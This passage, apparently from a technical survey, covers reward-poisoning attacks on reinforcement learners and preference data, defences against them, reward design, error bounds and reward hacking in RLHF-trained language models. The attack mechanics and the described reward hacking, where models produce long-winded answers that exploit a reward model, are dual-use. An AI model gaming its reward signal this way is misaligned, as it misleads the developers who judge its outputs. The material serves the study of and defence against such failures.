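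Yang and colleagues propose two methods of searching for flips. They give conditions under which these methods find the smallest set of flips, and other conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. In experiments on artificial data and on the Stanford Human Preferences data set, success depended strongly on how the features of the comparisons were related. The theory does not apply directly to large language models, because outside log-linear policies the effect of a flip generally changes with the policy's weights, so the attacker can no longer treat it as fixed.

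### Learning in spite of false rewards

A learner can also be designed to tolerate some tampering. Rangi and colleagues describe a 2021 online algorithm by Chen and colleagues whose regret is at most of the order of √T + C², where T is the number of steps and C is the total amount of tampering with rewards and transitions. Ignoring constants, the bound for a run of a million steps is about 1,000 without an attack and about 11,000 with C = 100. At C = 1,000 it reaches a million, as large as the number of steps, and is no longer useful. An attack therefore cannot defeat every good learner unless its total tampering grows at least as fast as √T, so the combined attack on actions and rewards uses about as little tampering as such an attack can.

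Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must plan while seeing only a poisoned reward table. They assume that the attacker made the smallest change that lets the target policy outperform every other policy by a margin of ε. The agent works out which true rewards such an attacker could have changed into the poisoned table, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across those possibilities.

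The batch attack on the running example shows how this works. The agent sees a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying. For an attacker who minimises the ℓ2 norm, the poisoned table is the nearest point to the true one in the region where the target wins by ε. The true table must therefore lie in a direction perpendicular to the edges of that region. If both states pay alike, the candidates are

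1 − α for moving and α for staying, for any α ≥ 0.

With α = 0 there was no attack, and α = 1 gives the actual rewards. The agent cannot tell which value is right.

Suppose the agent stays in a share p of its steps. Its average reward is then

(1 − p)(1 − α) + pα = 1 − p + α(2p − 1).

If p is less than a half, this can be arbitrarily bad, because α may be large. If p is at least a half, the worst case is α = 0, where the agent earns 1 − p, so the best choice is p = 0.5. An agent that starts in A or B with equal probability and tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to move earns 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, whatever α is. This also holds if the true rewards differ between the states. Always moving would have earned 0 in total, and always staying would have earned 10.

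More generally, the worst case for the defended policy is that there was no attack, so its true return is at least as high as the return calculated from the poisoned rewards. This defense lowers the agent's return when the rewards are genuine. If moving really earned 1 and staying earned 0, the coin-tossing agent would still earn 5, but it could have earned 10 by trusting the rewards it saw.

The defence also depends on what the agent assumes about the margin. The smallest attack leaves the target ahead of at least one alternative by exactly ε. In the example, moving beats staying by 1 under the rewards the agent sees. If the agent assumes that attackers never use a margin above 0.5, it will treat the rewards as genuine, always move and earn 0. If it allows for margins of up to 2, it will toss the coin and earn 5. A higher assumed limit protects the agent against more attackers, but it also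 makes the agent distrust genuine rewards more often.

An attacker who doesn't minimise the change can break the guarantee. Suppose it raises the reward for moving by 2 and leaves the reward for staying at 1. This change is larger than the minimal one in the ℓ2 norm, but the reward for moving is again exactly 1 higher than the reward for staying, so the agent again tosses a coin. The poisoned rewards lead it to expect at least 15, but it gets only 5.

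## 2021–2026: What the shared mathematics means for developers who design rewards

Rati Devidze, Goran Radanovic and Adish Singla, who co-wrote the 2020 work on attacking planning and learning agents with Rakhsha, then used the same methods for benign purposes. In 2021 they published a way to choose rewards that help an agent learn, and in 2022 Radanovic and Singla co-wrote a paper on steering an agent away from unacceptable actions. Both papers build on the attack programs and cite Zhang and Parkes.

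### Ruling out actions instead of fixing a policy

A developer often knows which actions are unacceptable without minding exactly how the agent does its task. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem and colleagues therefore give the designer a list of admissible actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only listed actions in the states it visits. Starting from the original rewards R̄, which describe the task, the designer looks for altered rewards R that

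minimise the maximum, over π, of ‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λρ(π).

Here π is any policy the agent might choose, ρ(π) is its score under the original rewards, and λ sets how much the designer cares about that score compared with the size of the change to the rewards. The agent might choose any policy that scores less than ε below the best under the altered rewards, and all of these policies must be admissible. Every inadmissible policy must therefore score at least ε below the best, so an agent that optimises only approximately still chooses an admissible policy. Admissible policies may tie with one another.

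Suppose that in the running example the designer objects only to staying in A, and that the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. The smallest change to the rewards that meets this requirement teaches the agent to move from A to B and stay there. With ε = 0.1, the change is about 0.22 in the ℓ2 norm, and it mostly lowers the reward for staying in A and raises the one for staying in B. The agent's score under the original rewards falls only from 1 to 0.95. "Always move" also avoids staying in A, but a designer who fixed it as the target would need a change of about 1.11, five times as large, and would reduce the score to 0.

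### Why the open choice is hard

With a fixed target policy, the rewards that work form a convex region, and a solver can find the nearest point in it. With several acceptable policies, each has its own region, and the union of these regions need not be convex. Suppose a single state has one unacceptable action with reward 1 and two acceptable actions with reward 0. Raising the reward of either acceptable action to 1.1 makes the agent choose it. Halfway between these two solutions, both acceptable actions have reward 0.55, and the agent chooses the unacceptable one.

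The problem is easy with one state because the designer can try each acceptable action in turn. It is also easy with many states if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. Banihashem and colleagues prove that in this case the designer should promote the acceptable action with the highest original reward in each state, and they give the exact solution. If two unacceptable actions in a one-state task earn 1 and 0.8, the best acceptable one earns 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the designer lowers the first two rewards to about 0.73 and raises the third to about 0.83. The 2018 attack on contextual bandits changed rewards in the same way, raising the target arm's reward and lowering those of the leading arms to a common level just below it.

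When actions affect the next state, the designer's choices interact. A higher reward in one state gives the agent more reason to go there from every state that leads to it, so the designer wants a few changes that each influence the agent's behavior in several states. This resembles a covering problem, and Banihashem and colleagues base their hardness proof on one called exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given collection of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once.

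They prove that even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find. Unless all such problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a change within a factor of

√((|S| · |A|)^(1 − p))

of the smallest one, for any constant p between 0 and 1. With 10,000 state-action pairs and p = 0.1, that factor is about 63. The result holds even when λ is zero and the designer ignores performance.

In 2008 the principal's budget made the choice hard, because paying for one action left less for the others. The designer of 2022 has no budget, but trying to keep the total change small links the states in much the same way. Linear environments pose a similar difficulty. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their test to a set of acceptable policies only if these policies all visit the same states. Otherwise, the designer has to test each policy separately to find out whether any of them is teachable.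 This is because rewards designed for one acceptable policy can lead the agent onto the route of another, into states where those rewards no longer control what it does.

### Bounds, a local search and three small worlds

Banihashem and colleagues make the problem easier to handle by having the designer pick one admissible policy and force it, while still searching over which one to pick. This remains hard to solve exactly, but the outcome is worse than the true optimum by at most a known amount. They also bound Φ, the size of the change plus λ times the performance the agent loses:

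(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · Δρ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min) · Δρ + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|).

Δρ is the gap in score between the best policy and the best admissible one, and μ_min is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits. When the rule forbids staying in A and λ is 1, both Δρ and μ_min are 0.05. The bounds are then about 0.05 and 5.05, and the true value is 0.27. The term with the margin makes up about four fifths of the upper bound. A second pair of bounds, which uses gaps in Q-values and adapts the proof of Ma and colleagues, is 0.1 and about 6.4.

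For practical use the paper offers a local search:

1. Start with the admissible policy that scores best on the original task, and calculate the change needed to force it.
2. Go through the states this policy visits, beginning with those where its action falls furthest short of the best one.
3. In each, forbid the current action, find the best remaining policy and calculate the change needed to force that one.
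4. If the new policy has a better balance of cost and performance, adopt it, keep the ban and return to step 2. Stop when no state offers an improvement.

The search never returns a policy worse than the one it starts from, but it may miss a better one. Banihashem and colleagues compared it with two simpler rules, one that forces the best admissible policy and one that forces the admissible policy whose largest shortfall in Q-value is smallest. The table gives the size of the change minus the agent's score on the original task, so lower is better.

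| Environment | Best admissible policy | Smallest shortfall | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the designer forbids steps along an unsafe edge. The search keeps the best admissible policy, which takes a longer path to the goal. The smallest-shortfall rule produces an agent that shuttles between the start and the cell below it and never reaches the goal. In the second environment, the designer forbids the action that leads to a goal worth 50, because someone might tamper with it after deployment. Two goals remain, and the search directs the agent to the one worth 5 instead of the one worth 10, because this requires a smaller change to the rewards. In the third environment, the agent is rewarded for walking on grass that the designer wants to preserve. The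 search again selects a less rewarding goal because it requires a smaller change.

A developer who can rewrite rewards freely might not want to accept a worse policy in exchange for a smaller change to the rewards. The size of the change matters if the original rewards carry information worth keeping, or if someone has to pay for the difference. Otherwise, the developer can force the best admissible policy. The method also needs a known environment whose states can be listed in a table, and Banihashem and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

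### Fewer rewards in better places

Rewards that specify exactly what a developer wants are often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and an agent may take a long time to find them. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts usually replace them with denser rewards designed by trial and error. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues replace part of this process with optimisation in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where "explicable" means that the rewards speed up learning but are few enough for a person to check.

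Their designer knows the original task and its best policies. The new rewards must satisfy a condition familiar from the attacks,

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ(s),

for every wrong action a in every state s, where π† is a policy that is optimal for the original task. The margin δ(s) is the smallest lead that a right action already has over a wrong one in that state, so the designer doesn't have to choose an ε. Any policy that is optimal under the new rewards is then also optimal for the task.

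The attackers used such conditions to find the smallest change, whereas Devidze and colleagues let the rewards change by any amount up to a maximum size and look for the most informative ones. They measure how informative a reward function is by calculating how much more the right action earns than the alternatives when the agent counts only the next h steps, then comparing that margin with the full margin in the original task. In a corridor where the only reward is ten steps away, an agent that looks five steps ahead sees no difference between walking towards it and walking away. Potential-based shaping with the optimal values as potentials removes the problem, because the right action then has its full margin even at h = 0. But it puts a reward on almost every state, which makes the rewards hard for a person to read.

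Devidze and colleagues therefore limit the number of states that may carry a reward. Once the states are chosen, finding the best rewards is a concave problem that standard software can solve. Choosing the states is harder, so their method adds them one at a time, each time picking the state that makes the rewards most informative. Under some technical assumptions, this method is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

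They tested the method on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95. As a comparison, they hand-picked five important cells and gave each a reward of +1 for the right action and −1 for the others. A Q-learner trained on these rewards settled on a poor policy, but it learned the task with optimised rewards on the same five cells. Three cells chosen by the method without expert advice worked about as well.

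The paper attributes the failure to "reward bugs", which are known pitfalls of hand-made rewards. The classic example is a loop. Suppose the agent is at the last of the five cells and the goal is five steps away. If it takes the rewarded action and then goes to the goal, its discounted total is 1 + 0.95⁵ × 10, or about 8.7. If it instead takes the action, steps back and repeats this forever, it collects 1 at every other step, for a discounted total of about 10.3. Both figures ignore the random slips in the simulation. Ma and colleagues' attack on their first maze also used a reward the agent could collect repeatedly. Potential-based shaping cannot create such loops.

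In a second test, the agent had to move along a line to fetch a key and carry it to the goal. The researchers simplified the continuous line to 40 states before designing the rewards. The agent failed to learn from the original rewards but learned from the designed ones, which included a high reward for picking up the key. In both tests, the designer had to solve the task, or a simplified version of it, before designing the rewards, so the method suits a teacher better than someone looking for an unknown solution. Devidze and colleagues also suggest that sparse rewards could help people notice poisoning, but they didn't test this. Devidze's 2025 thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, continues this work.

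### How large a mistake the bounds allow

The bounds on attacks also apply to honest mistakes, because they don't depend on intent. If an attacker must change some reward by at least a given amount to make a learner adopt a policy, smaller mistakes cannot make the learner adopt it either. With the ℓ∞ norm and the margin set to zero, the lower bound of Ma and colleagues therefore gives a tolerance for reward errors. A target policy cannot become optimal if every error is less than ½(1 − γ) times the policy's largest shortfall. If errors can exceed ½(1 + γ) times that shortfall, some pattern of errors makes the policy optimal.

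For "always move" in the running example, these limits are again 0.05 and 0.95, and an error just above 0.5 in every reward can reverse the best policy.

Much smaller errors can change part of the policy. Suppose the reward for staying in A is too low by slightly more than 0.05, and the rewards for staying in B and for moving out of A are too high by the same amount. An agent in A then expects just under 9.5 from staying. It expects slightly more than 0.05 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.5 from moving to B and staying there, so it moves. The lower bound is exact for this policy, and no general guarantee could allow larger errors.

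The damage is small, however. In truth the agent loses one reward of 1 on the way and earns the full amount ever after. If no reward is wrong by more than d, no policy's value is wrong by more than d/(1 − γ). The policy that looks best can therefore fall short of the one that is best by at most

2d/(1 − γ),

or 20d in the running example. With d = 0.05 the bound is 1, which is what the agent in A loses by moving to B. With d = 0.5 it is 10, the entire value that the agent loses by always moving. For a developer this is the more useful guarantee, since it limits the harm even where the policy changes. It also shows why long horizons are demanding: at γ = 0.99, the same error can cost ten times as much.

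These are worst cases, in which every error pushes in the most harmful direction. An attacker can cause this, and so can a systematic mistake, such as a sensor that reads too high in one place. Random errors rarely combine this way. Suppose the learner of Ma and colleagues has 100 records of each action in each state, and every recorded reward contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because the learner averages the records, its estimates are typically off by 0.1, twice the tolerance. It has about a 46 per cent chance of preferring one state to the other and moving there to stay, which is harmless, but its chance of learning "always move" is far below one in a trillion. With 10,000 records of each action, the typical error falls to 0.01, and even the harmless change becomes extremely unlikely. More data of the same kind would not reduce the error from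 a biased sensor.

### When the rewards are themselves learned

The reassuring figures for random error come from an environment with only four rewards. An agent picks the option that looks best, and when there are many options, that is often one whose reward the developer has overestimated. Suppose one action is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent chooses wrongly about 1 per cent of the time when there is one worthless alternative, and almost half the time when there are a thousand.

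Language models choose among far more responses than that, and developers usually train them on rewards from a model of human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat each prompt as a separate decision, with the response as the action and no later steps. With no later steps, γ = 0 and both bounds equal half the advantage of the best response, so the tolerance is exact.

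The tolerance must hold for every possible response, but developers can measure a reward model's accuracy only on responses that somebody has compared. The average error on those can be small even when the error on other responses is large. In the running example, suppose 9,990 records of staying have correct rewards and 10 records of moving have a reward of 3 instead of 0. The average error is only 0.003 per record, but an agent that plans with these rewards will always move and earn nothing.

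Liu and colleagues describe the same gap between accuracy and outcome for language models. A reward model that predicts held-out comparisons well can still lead to large regret once a developer optimises against it, because training shifts the language model towards responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data. They call this reward hacking. It typically produces repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well under the reward model but that people judge poor.

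*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this account with experiments that trained language models using several reward models. Accuracy alone did not predict how much the reward would rise. Reward models that were accurate on a standard data set, but inaccurate on the language model's own responses, trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The variance of the scores across those responses predicted the rise better, which fits the work on informative rewards, since an agent learns little from scores that hardly differ. Variance and accuracy together best predicted the true quality of the responses.

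*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the shift by retraining the reward model from time to time, with more weight on the comparisons that resemble what the language model now produces. Retraining is needed because a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses gives inconsistent estimates for the updated policy, which even unlimited data from the starting policy would not correct. The method improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Because it only reweights existing comparisons, it cannot supply judgments on responses unlike any that people have compared.

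Liu and colleagues describe two other remedies, both related to ideas from the tabular work. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting point. They can also subtract one that grows with the reward model's uncertainty about a response. Either way, they penalise departures from familiar behaviour because this leaves the rewards for that behaviour almost unchanged. The off-target attackers penalised departures for a similar reason. Developers can also average several reward models, but this removes only the errors that the models don't share.

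### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A developer who compares a learned reward with a known one needs a measure that ignores harmless differences. The norms in the attack papers don't ignore them, since even adding a constant to every reward counts as a change. A reward function with very small values is also close to its negative in any norm, even though the two reward opposite behavior.

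Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid both problems. One version begins by replacing every reward with

c(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the value, under the rewards R, of some fixed policy such as choosing at random. This amounts to shaping with V as the potential, and any two reward functions that differ only by shaping end up the same. The next step divides the results by their norm, so that scale no longer matters. The last step measures the ordinary distance between the two standardised tables.

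If the agent chooses at random, every state in the running example has a value of 5. Staying then gets c = 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 and moving gets −0.5. Teaching "always move" with a margin of 1 reverses the signs in this table, whether the designer uses bonuses, deductions or half of each. The three resulting reward functions are therefore at distance 0 from one another and at distance 2 from the original, the largest possible with the ℓ2 norm. The slight errors that send the agent from A to B produce a distance of about 0.1.

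Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies alike, and that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on regret. When the distance is small, improving a policy under one reward function cannot cause much loss under the other, but when it is large, some such improvement causes a large loss. The constants in these bounds depend on the environment, so the distance alone does not determine the size of the loss.

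They compared about 49,000 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for this version, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure that also ignores shaping and scale. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked five reward functions in the expected order, but the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was about 0.9 when it should have been 0. The larger practical obstacle is that the calculation requires both reward functions, and a developer who is learning a reward from human judgments doesn't have the true one. The distance is useful for testing a learning method on tasks where the true reward is known, and for checking whether an edit to a reward function could change what an agent does.

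### What a developer can check before training

A developer with a particular policy in mind can choose rewards that make it optimal by a margin. If the intended action's value exceeds that of every alternative by at least g in every state, the policy stays optimal as long as the error in each reward is smaller than (1 − γ)g/2. Scaling up all the rewards widens this margin but adds no safety if the errors grow with them, as they would with a faulty sensor. If the designer has misunderstood the task and the rewards favour a bad policy, the margin protects that policy instead.

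Developers can check whether the intended policy is optimal by testing single departures, which means changing one action in one state, returning to the policy afterwards and comparing the totals. This can expose a loop without simulating it. In the earlier example with the hand-made reward of 1, suppose the agent is just past the rewarded cell and the goal reward is four steps further on. Going straight ahead is worth 0.95⁴ × 10, or about 8.15. Stepping back once, collecting the 1 again and continuing to the goal is worth 0.95 + 0.95² × 8.15, or about 8.30. Stepping back gives the higher total, so the rewards have a bug. The test is conclusive only if it covers every state and the totals are accurate. In a large environment, developers can only sample states, so they may miss a rare one where a departure raises the total. With a neural network, retraining one response also tends to change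 others, so developers can evaluate a single departure but may not be able to teach it in isolation.

Developers also choose between rewarding compliance and penalising departures. In the two-state environment the agent's decision is the same either way, because the task never ends. In a task that can end, a bonus at every step gives the agent a reason not to finish. If a delivery robot gets 10 for arriving and 1 for every step in its lane, with a discount factor of 0.95, driving in its lane forever is worth 20. A penalty for leaving the lane creates no such incentive, although an agent that risks a penalty on every route may do best by not setting out.

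Penalties are also harder to check. A well-trained agent seldom incurs them, so developers can learn little from its record about whether the penalties are correct, or even present, in states it avoids. An agent that learns by acting must break a rule a few times to discover the penalty, which may be unacceptable outside a simulation.

A designer can't teach a policy that the rewards can't express, whatever values the designer chooses. For example, rewards on states alone can't teach "always move", and rewards that depend only on the article can't teach the website to show X in the morning and Y in the evening. When rewards are a weighted sum of known features, a designer can test for this in advance with a simplified version of the program by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues. That program requires the attacker to leave the rewards for the target's own actions unchanged. The designer can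 drop this condition and look for the weights that give the intended policy the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no weights will make the policy the only best one, and the designer needs another feature, such as one that combines the article with the time of day. The test assumes fixed features, but a neural network learns its own, and these can differ between training runs.
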